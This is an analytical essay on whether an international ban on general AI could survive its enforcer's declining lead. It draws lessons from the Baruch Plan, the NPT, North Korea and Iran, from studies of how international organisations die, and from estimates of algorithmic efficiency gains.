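In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors could not police nuclear plants that governments owned, because the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes. The committee wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that, if the scheme broke down and governments seized the plants on their own soil, none of them would be far ahead.

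The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working, and would hand over its knowledge in stages.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. It would have to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States destroyed its bombs, American scientists would know how to make more, and Soviet scientists would not. The plan would also have put Soviet nuclear industry under an authority with a Western majority, and let foreign inspectors into a country that relied on secrecy for its defence. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban the bomb and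 destroy all stocks within three months, with each government punishing its own violators. That would have ended the American advantage at once and left no good way to check whether the Soviet Union was complying. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought he would have wanted a Soviet bomb even if the Americans had been more open. But the Soviet objection would also apply to a ban on general AI, because a ban that stops everyone where they are would leave the leader ahead in whatever it does not cover, including the knowledge needed to restart development.

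Some Americans wanted to impose a freeze by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The government never tried, partly because it lacked the means. The historian David Alan Rosenberg reported in 1982 that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30–40%. They did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

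The public also wanted its soldiers home, many officials thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong, and the government believed it had more time. Groves had expected the monopoly to last up to 20 years, largely because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade uranium ore. But the Soviet Union found enough in its own territory and in Eastern Europe. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

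The models of preventive war suggest that a declining enforcer is most tempted to strike at the start, when its lead is largest. The American example shows that it may not strike, even with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. It also shows why Turchin's first step, knowing how large one's advantage is, would be hard to carry out. The United States overestimated how long its lead would last, and although it could devastate Soviet cities with the bomb, this gave it no control over research in Soviet laboratories.

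### A treaty among unequal members

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT together, after Britain, France and China had also tested the bomb. The treaty recognises only states that had tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* puts the membership at 191 states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

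The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. In 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States campaigned hard for indefinite extension, more than 100 states came to support it, and the members adopted it without a vote. The timing fits Ikenberry's advice to settle lasting rules at the height of one's power, since the Soviet Union had recently collapsed and no rival was close to the United States.

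By agreeing to make the treaty permanent, states without nuclear weapons gave up their best bargaining chip, the threat to let it lapse. In return they received promises on disarmament and on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which the nuclear powers have mostly not kept. States negotiating a ban on general AI would face the same choice. If members had to renew the ban regularly, a state could wait for the next renewal and leave, but a permanent ban would give members less leverage over an enforcer that broke its own promises.

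### Two accounts of what the backers did

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the superpowers worked together to enforce the NPT even as they competed almost everywhere else. Both had learned from experience that an ally with its own bomb is harder to manage. The Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear programme before the two countries fell out. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966.

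Coe and Vaynman combine two common views of the regime: that it is a cartel in which the powerful force everyone else to go without nuclear weapons, and that it is a grand bargain most states accept because it benefits them. In their theory, the superpowers have to coerce some states, but this is practical only if most of the others comply voluntarily. They support this with records of the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. In 1977, for instance, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and Western pressure helped stop it.

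If they are right, a regime can survive the weakening of one backer as long as another still wants to enforce it and few states need coercion. In the years around the Soviet Union's collapse, the NPT gained members, including South Africa, China, France and Ukraine. But this was an easy test because the United States was then at its strongest. The regime would be in more danger if its backers stopped working together, even if each remained powerful. By analogy, a ban on general AI might depend less on American or Chinese superiority than on whether the two countries would punish each other's friends.

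In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives the United States most of the credit for the regime's wide membership. She argues that American officials spent decades persuading, rewarding and pressuring other governments to join the treaty and accept later additions, such as stricter inspections. States with close ties to the United States generally needed less persuading. Cuba, which had few reasons to please Washington, did not join until 2002.

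Gibbons considers declining American influence a serious threat to the regime and notes that China has not taken on the same work. Her argument is more troubling for a ban than Coe and Vaynman's, because a ban would constantly need new rules as technology changed. If the main backer weakened, existing members might remain out of habit, but new rules would lack a sponsor.

American protection also helped. The United States made South Korea and Taiwan abandon secret nuclear work in the 1970s, which it could do because both relied on it for defence. Polls now regularly find that around 70% of South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb, partly because they doubt American protection.

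### What happened when denial stopped working

A bomb can use uranium that is around 90% uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. During the Second World War the United States enriched uranium mainly by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, who describes the Oak Ridge plant as employing 12,000 people at its peak, covering 44 acres and using nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Such a plant would have been very hard to hide.

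The gas centrifuge made enrichment much easier. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope moves outwards and engineers can draw off the lighter one. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

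Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with once-secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly all states could make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold, and that a secret plant would be extremely hard to detect. Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) reports that 14 of the countries acquired centrifuges with very modest resources, and that access to technology stopped being much of a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

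However, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* reports that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. An early American study helps reconcile the two accounts. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the contractor Union Carbide thought that even a fairly undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need help to do it quickly. Export controls may therefore delay proliferation without permanently preventing it.

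Since the late 1970s, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its six. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have enrichment plants but no nuclear weapons. Kemp wants institutions to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, since technology controls alone can no longer prevent proliferation.

The nuclear record is probably the best historical evidence that a ban could outlast its enforcer's ability to deny others the technology, but the analogy needs care. Algorithmic progress could allow a small facility to develop general AI where a huge one was once needed, as the centrifuge did for uranium enrichment. But most governments have little use for a nuclear bomb if their neighbours don't have one, and they can get nuclear electricity without it. General AI might bring enormous profits and scientific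 advances as well as military power, so more governments would want it, as would many companies.

### Whether the treaty itself made a difference

The NPT's effect is hard to measure because states that never wanted the bomb had little reason not to join. Suppose there are 160 uninterested states, of which 150 join, and 20 interested ones, of which 10 join. Half of the interested states start a weapons programme, whether or not they joined. The treaty then has 160 members, five of which have a programme (about 3%), and there are 20 non-members, five of which have one (25%). Membership would seem to cut the risk by a factor of eight, even though the treaty has no effect in this example.

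Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used states' decisions about many other treaties to estimate how willing each government was to make such commitments, then compared NPT members with non-members that seemed similarly willing. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This suggests that the treaty changed what some states did, as well as attracting states that would have abstained anyway.

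The correction works only if a government's record on other treaties is a good guide to how much it wants nuclear weapons. A government could sign conventions on trade or human rights while fearing a nuclear neighbour. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 quantitative studies with varied results and discusses whether statistics can settle the question. Few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and almost every state now belongs to the NPT, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

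Even if the effect is real, we would not know which part of the regime produced it. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* credits the regime with providing the kind of information that Keohane valued, and adds that domestic politics can help make a government keep its commitments. Those benefits might survive the decline of the treaty's backers. But members that cheat also face pressure from those backers, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison cannot show how members would behave without it.

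### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded to see two suspicious sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon in 1994. North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, and the United States chose a deal. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. Later it secretly bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The deal collapsed after the United States confronted North Korea over enrichment in 2002. North Korea left the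 treaty in January 2003, claiming that only one day of its old notice period remained, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

American military superiority was overwhelming throughout, but North Korea could do unacceptable harm with conventional weapons, and China did not want the North Korean government to collapse. A state trying to build general AI might protect itself in the same way, with nuclear missiles or a powerful ally, however good the enforcer's narrow tools were.

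The NPT survived, though. No other member has left, and neither South Korea nor Japan has built a bomb in response. But the nuclear regime can tolerate a few violators, so its survival is weak evidence about how long a ban would last if a single failure could end it.

### The 2015 Iran deal and its expiry dates

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon, known as its breakout time, from two or three months to about a year. But the main limits would last only 10 or 15 years. President Obama had admitted in April 2015 that the breakout time could shrink almost to zero by about year 13.

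Critics, including the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could keep to the deal, grow richer as sanctions ended, and wait until it could legally build a large enrichment industry. Supporters replied that Iran's NPT promise never to build a bomb would not expire, and that a later American president could still use force.

This argument was never tested, because the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. IAEA inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them.

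| Limit in the deal | When it would have ended | When Iran first broke it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 kg of enriched uranium | January 2031 | July 2019 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | January 2031 | July 2019 |
| No uranium enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | January 2031 | November 2019 |
| Only first-generation centrifuges producing enriched uranium | January 2026 | September 2019 |

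Iran broke all these limits more than six years before they were due to end, so their expiry cannot have directly caused the breach. The obvious explanation is that Iran had lost the economic benefits it was promised. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days. If the deal had survived, the limits on centrifuges would have loosened by now, but Iran would still be allowed only 300 kg of low-enriched uranium.

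The expiry dates did contribute to the collapse, because they influenced the United States' decision to leave. President Trump named them among his reasons, along with Iran's missiles and support for armed groups. This resembles the commitment problem in the formal models. The United States was unwilling to keep a bargain that would leave Iran stronger in ten years, and it left while Iran was still complying.

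The deal also got around the veto problem that had troubled Baruch. Any participant could restore the old UN sanctions by complaining that Iran was in serious breach, and no veto could block it. This power was due to lapse in October 2025, and here too the approaching deadline pushed the enforcers to act. Britain, France and Germany used the power that August, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

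### Iran and the treaty in late 2026

Bombing has damaged Iran's nuclear plants and left inspectors knowing much less about its uranium. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. The IAEA put Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% (Liechtenstein 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*). The agency's head said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

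The United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran in February 2026, and preventing an Iranian bomb was one of Trump's main stated reasons. In June the United States and Iran reached an interim deal. The Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. The two sides left the nuclear details for later talks, which stalled.

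On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China can veto any punishment. After the board took the same step in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions.

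By mid-November inspectors had still not checked the uranium. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack. Since the 2025 war Iran had let inspectors into some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station in September (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, December 2026). If an enforcer of a ban on general AI bombed a data centre, its inspectors could lose access in the same way, and it would then know less about where the surviving chips had gone.

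The NPT's members have also found it harder to agree. Their review conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document, the third in a row to do so. According to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its facilities. The conference president also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural agreement on strengthening the reviews. The next conference is due in 2031.

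Coe and Vaynman's theory helps explain this. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers still cooperated in New York to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. They agreed on protecting their privilege but no longer on whom to punish. In 2024, Russia had already vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The great powers' other quarrels, not a loss of American technological superiority, had made enforcement less valuable to them than their friendships with the states they were supposed to restrain.

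The treaty remains in force despite the failed conference. The more serious danger is that Iran will leave it. In November, an Iranian parliamentary committee chairman said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision from the leadership (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Iran has prepared several bills on leaving the NPT*). Russia and China do not support withdrawal (Melnikova, 2026, *Iran's early exit from the NPT should not be expected*), so some of the old shared interest seems to survive. If Iran did leave and build a bomb, others might follow. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would match an Iranian bomb as soon as possible. The enforcers, who already disagree about coercing Iran, would then have more states to coerce.

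## Statistical studies: how long international institutions and treaties last

Political scientists have counted the international organisations that died and compared them with those that survived. Their data cover hundreds of organisations over two centuries, so the results depend less on which cases a researcher picks. But most of these studies measure only whether an organisation still exists, and a ban on general AI could still exist long after states stopped obeying it.

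### How many organisations have died

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, tracked 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2006. Each had a written charter, at least three member states and some permanent administration. By 2016, 216 (39%) had ceased to exist. She counted an organisation as dead if its treaty expired, its members dissolved it, it merged with another, a successor replaced it, or it was inactive for at least ten years. In an earlier version of her data, the organisations that died had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them died within their first two decades.

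The Correlates of War dataset, another common source, gives a similar total. It lists 200 terminations among 534 organisations, according to *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra and colleagues, 2023). The share is lower if an organisation counts as surviving when a successor replaces it, as the World Trade Organization replaced the GATT in 1995. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) uses this method and finds that 136 of 532 organisations died. That is about a quarter of them, or 0.7% a year. If that rate stayed constant, about one organisation in five would die within 30 years.

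### Existing, functioning and having an effect

By the usual definition, an international organisation is alive if it has at least three member states, a secretariat, and a plenary meeting at least once every ten years. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, applied this test to a sample of 150 organisations. In 2014, 89 were alive, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by successors and 9 had become part of another organisation. The test does not measure compliance, so an organisation overseeing a ban on general AI could count as alive even if some of its members were secretly building the AI it forbids.

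*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) examined whether international economic organisations since 1950 were functioning as well as whether they still existed. About 52% were functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and the other 38% were what Gray calls zombies, which survive in name but do little. About two in five of the organisations that still existed were therefore zombies.

| Study | Sample | What counts as survival | Main figures |
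|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 organisations founded 1815–2006 | Still active in 2016, with no merger or successor | 39% dead |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 532 organisations, 1909–2014 | Three members, a secretariat and a plenary every ten years, or a successor | 26% dead |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 organisations, 1815–2014 | The same test, with successors and mergers as separate groups | 24% dead, 11% replaced, 6% absorbed |
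| Gray | Economic organisations since 1950 | Still functioning | 52% alive, 38% zombies, 10% dead |

In a policy brief from August 2026, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and other activities with its own past record. This might reveal stagnation early, but it could easily miss a failing ban, because states waiting for the enforcer to lose its technological lead would still attend meetings, and quarrels over suspected violations would make the ban's officials busier. None of these four studies measures whether members obey the rules. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to do something closer to that for the NPT.

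The Bank for International Settlements, one of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's case studies, was created in 1930 mainly to handle the reparations that the Treaty of Versailles had imposed on Germany. Those payments ended in 1932, so the bank concentrated on its second task, helping central banks cooperate. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference called for its liquidation, but European central bankers wanted to keep it, and it still operates today. It counts as a survivor in her data, although its main task failed after two years.

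An organisation that is dissolved has not always failed. If researchers learned how to control general AI, governments might lift the ban because they no longer needed it.

### Which organisations live longest

Debre and Dijkstra looked for features that lower an organisation's yearly risk of death, and the clearest was a large staff. In their full model for 1945–2014, organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had about a tenth of the risk of smaller ones, and in the model that goes back to 1815, they had a little under a quarter. Officials can help an organisation survive by brokering compromises, finding new tasks and looking for money. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, for example, the agency lobbied other governments to give more.

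A ban on general AI would need many inspectors, so this seems encouraging. But governments may give more staff to organisations they already value, in which case a large staff would be partly a sign of support. Debre and Dijkstra also had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. They classified an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy. Some large organisations that failed may therefore have been counted as small, which would make a large staff look more protective than it is.

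Only four large organisations in the sample died. Two were the League of Nations and an agency for computing. The other two, the Rhineland Commission and Comecon, resemble an imposed ban more than most of the survivors do. The Rhineland Commission governed the Allied occupation of western Germany after the First World War, and Comecon coordinated the economies of the Soviet bloc. Debre and Dijkstra link the commission's end to German rearmament, but the Allies closed it in 1930, when they left the Rhineland and before Germany rearmed openly. Comecon dissolved in 1991 as Soviet power collapsed. Neither organisation's staff could save it once its backers had lost the will or the power to maintain it. Beyond this sample, *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, a much lower death rate than among minor ones.

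Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that young organisations, small ones and those concerned with security were the most likely to die. Security organisations died more than twice as often as technical ones, such as those that set standards or coordinate postal services. Young organisations were especially vulnerable between 1939 and 1949, when 55% of those less than ten years old died, about twice the overall rate.

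A ban on general AI would be a new security agreement. It could recruit many members, which seems to help an organisation last, because one with 150 members can survive losing several. But for a ban, including every state able to build general AI would matter much more than the number of members.

### End dates and exit clauses

In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), Barbara Koremenos argued that governments unsure how an agreement's benefits will turn out may prefer to sign for a limited time and renegotiate once they know more. Her main example was the NPT, which negotiators limited to an initial term after Italy, West Germany and others resisted a permanent treaty.

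A made-up example shows how a time limit can make a government more willing to sign a ban. Suppose the government thinks it is equally likely to gain 4 units a year from the ban or lose 6, and that it will find out which after five years. If it has to commit for ten years, it expects to lose 10 units, so it refuses. If it can leave after five, it expects to lose 5 units by then. It stays only if it is gaining 4 a year, which adds 10 units on average over the next five years. Overall, it expects to gain 5 units, so it signs.

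In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos tested her ideas on a random sample of 234 treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that states facing more uncertainty were more likely to include flexible terms. An end date lets them adjust to lasting changes, while an escape clause lets a member suspend its obligations during a temporary problem such as a recession.

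These results mostly explain how states design treaties, so they are weaker evidence about how long treaties last. Koremenos did expect a connection, and Debre and Dijkstra quote her view that agreements designed for uncertainty "are less likely to be reneged upon". But when Debre and Dijkstra tested several kinds of flexibility, including exit clauses and loosely worded mandates, they found no clear effect on survival. Majority voting was a partial exception, because organisations that used it were at high risk in their first years but after about ten years were safer than those that needed consensus.

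The two sets of results may not conflict. A flexible treaty could discourage cheating without making the organisation that runs it last longer. States may also choose flexible terms where they expect trouble, which could hide any benefit of flexibility. Debre and Dijkstra combined end dates and amendment procedures in one measure, so their study cannot isolate the effect of end dates.

Much about general AI is very uncertain, so by Koremenos's reasoning governments would probably want a ban with a limited term. But that reasoning applies only if they can still fix a bad agreement when the term ends, and a state that had been waiting for that date might build general AI while the others were negotiating. Governments could reduce this risk by making the ban permanent and setting dates only for reviewing details, such as the limit on training compute. The old limit would stay in force until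 they agreed on a new one.

### Why states leave

In earlier work, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states tend to leave international organisations when their preferences diverge from other members' or when other states have left. Levels of democracy in the country and the organisation also mattered, but nationalism was not linked to withdrawal between 1975 and 2014. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 488 exits since 1914 and describe exits as often strategic, costly and temporary. In their 2024 data, the state later rejoined in 40% of cases.

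By this account, a ban would be most at risk if one capable state came to see general AI as much less dangerous than the others did. Its withdrawal could then lead rivals to withdraw too, for fear of falling behind. However, a state that was waiting for a chance to break the ban might not appear in the withdrawal data until it was ready to do so.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also tested whether departures cause organisations to end. On average, departures made no clear difference, even when several states left. But when a founding member left, the risk of the organisation ending in the following year was about five times as high, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to 20 times. Some of these departures were probably symptoms of a wider failure. For instance, founding members left the Warsaw Pact as the Soviet bloc was breaking up, which would have ended the alliance anyway.

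### When a leading member leaves or declines

None of these studies isolates the effect of gradual decline in a member that had been enforcing the rules. The closest evidence comes from cases where powerful members left and from general shifts in power.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas identified 51 organisations that had lost an economically powerful member, meaning one in the top fifth of countries by GDP or among the organisation's three largest economies. Only five of the 51 died. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. All 12 survived, and the United States later rejoined six. The UN's industrial development agency lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the 1990s, but it cut its staff, reorganised and kept its other main donors.

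In their statistical model, an organisation's estimated risk of death falls almost to zero after it loses a powerful member. An effect that large is hard to believe. The most likely explanation is that no organisation in the model died in the year after such a departure. A one-year window can miss later deaths. For example, Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, and the association collapsed a few years later. The results were mostly similar over longer periods, but departures that proved permanent were associated with a somewhat higher risk of death.

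Data on 115 American withdrawals from multilateral institutions between 1945 and 2020 suggest that an institution copes better if another state takes the lead or if it has substantial authority of its own. This fits Snidal's argument that a small group can replace a hegemon. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave dozens more organisations, and those withdrawals should eventually provide a better test.

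A powerful state that leaves an organisation can return with its power intact, and the remaining members may reform the organisation to win it back. A declining enforcer, by contrast, may stay, pay its share and attend every meeting while its threats become less credible.

Debre and Dijkstra came closest to testing the effect of a dominant state's decline. They measured how unevenly power was spread among an organisation's members, partly to capture such decline, and found no clear effect on whether organisations died. This mildly supports Keohane's claim that institutions can outlive a hegemon, but with only 36 deaths in the sample, they could have missed a moderate effect. Their index of power is also based on things like soldiers, steel production and population, so it would not capture a shrinking lead in surveillance software.

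Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's results are less reassuring. When power was shifting quickly among the major states, between 18% and 35% of existing organisations died per decade, compared with at most 19% in calmer periods. Many of those deaths came during the world wars, so they are hard to attribute to the shift in power alone. The years from 1989 to 1998 are a better comparison because Soviet power collapsed without a world war. In that decade 18% of organisations died, three times the rate of the previous decade. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni acknowledges that it is hard to separate a loss of power from a loss of usefulness using population-wide figures, since the same upheaval often causes both.

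### Organisations that restrain their members

Most of the organisations in these studies deal with economic or technical matters, and many help members do things they already want to do. Leaving the international postal system, for example, would mainly make a country's own post worse. High survival rates among technical organisations are therefore weak evidence that a ban on general AI would last, because a country might gain a great deal by breaking it.

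Commodity organisations are a closer match, because many tried to keep prices up by limiting supply, while each producer could gain by selling more. Three of the five organisations that ended after losing a powerful member were commodity bodies. The International Tin Council had a similar end. New technology reduced demand for tin in the early 1980s, the United States and Brazil did not sign the council's new agreement in 1982, and producers outside the agreement kept adding to the supply. By 1985 the council could no longer support the price, and it closed in 1990. A ban on general AI would face the same pressures from new technology and from states outside it.

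The International Whaling Commission is one of the few organisations in this literature that enforces a prohibition. Its moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. Japan tried for years to have it lifted, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas use the commission as an example of resilience because it survived and its remaining members were more united against whaling, but the moratorium no longer bound Japan, its strongest opponent.

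## Measurements: how fast an enforcer's lead in AI would shrink

Rivals could end a ban on general AI simply by catching up technologically, because AI methods spread quickly, although they did not end the earlier prohibitions this way. Researchers now measure the gaps in AI between countries and between companies every few months, so there is more direct evidence on this part of the question than on most others.

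An enforcer has to compare its lead over rivals with the lead it needs, which grows as general AI becomes cheaper to build and easier to hide. An enforcer could stay six months ahead of every rival for decades and still lose control, because a project that once filled a data centre could eventually fit in a basement.

All the measurements come from companies and countries racing each other with no ban in force, and a ban would greatly change some of the numbers.

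### How quickly the forbidden work gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress, which includes better model designs, data and training methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁴ operations of training today. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, it reaches 10²² operations after about 4.2 years. At 6-fold a year this takes 2.6 years, and at 60-fold it takes 1.1 years.

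If an Nvidia H100, the chip analysts commonly use as a unit, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand of them would need about 29 days for the original training run. After the hundredfold improvement, ten chips could do the job in the same time, so the enforcer would have to detect equipment that fits in a cupboard rather than a warehouse.

Most published estimates are near the bottom of Barnett's range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists several, including one that the training compute needed for a given level of language performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a main estimate of about 6-fold. Its direct comparisons of individual models range from 2-fold to 400-fold,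 but it treats them as unreliable because there is so little data. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate 3.5-fold, with a margin of error from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. Older studies mostly tracked pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill and his colleagues used the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which also reflects improvements in later training. This measure is more relevant to a ban but less precise.

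The gains may also be much smaller for someone working in secret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, but that 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from changes that help more as developers use more compute. The remaining changes improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold in eleven years. If today's methods behave the same way, someone with ten hidden chips would benefit far less than a company with 100,000, and the times in the example above are too short.

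Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders typically overestimated the amount. A government that relied on those estimates would have set its compute limit too high.

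Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss would not become outdated as algorithms improved. But pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns in later training, and inspectors could not measure it in a model that a state kept secret.

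### How a ban would slow algorithmic progress

Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take computing power. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to

*E*^λ / *A*^β,

where *E* is the compute used for experiments and *A* is the efficiency already reached. λ measures how much extra compute helps, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If a ban halved the growth of compute, it would therefore also halve the rate of algorithmic progress.

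If a ban completely stopped the growth of experimental compute, progress would slow but not stop. Under the same equation, efficiency after *t* years would be (1 + β*gt*)^(1/β) times its starting level, where *g* is the initial growth rate. The last column of the table uses β = 0.5, chosen only for illustration.

| Yearly gain before the ban | Years to a hundredfold gain with no ban | If compute grows half as fast | If experimental compute stops growing |
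|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 | 16 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

With β = 1, the last column would be 90, 55 and 24 years. So whether a cap on compute gains ten years or fifty depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find, which nobody has measured well.

In the basic model, computing power is the only limit on research. Whitfill and his colleagues also try a version that includes human researchers, who have roughly twice the weight of compute in finding better algorithms. In that version, halving the growth of compute slows the growth in AI's abilities by about 45% instead of 50%. A government that capped chips but left researchers alone would therefore still allow a good deal of progress. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold development back for more than a few months.

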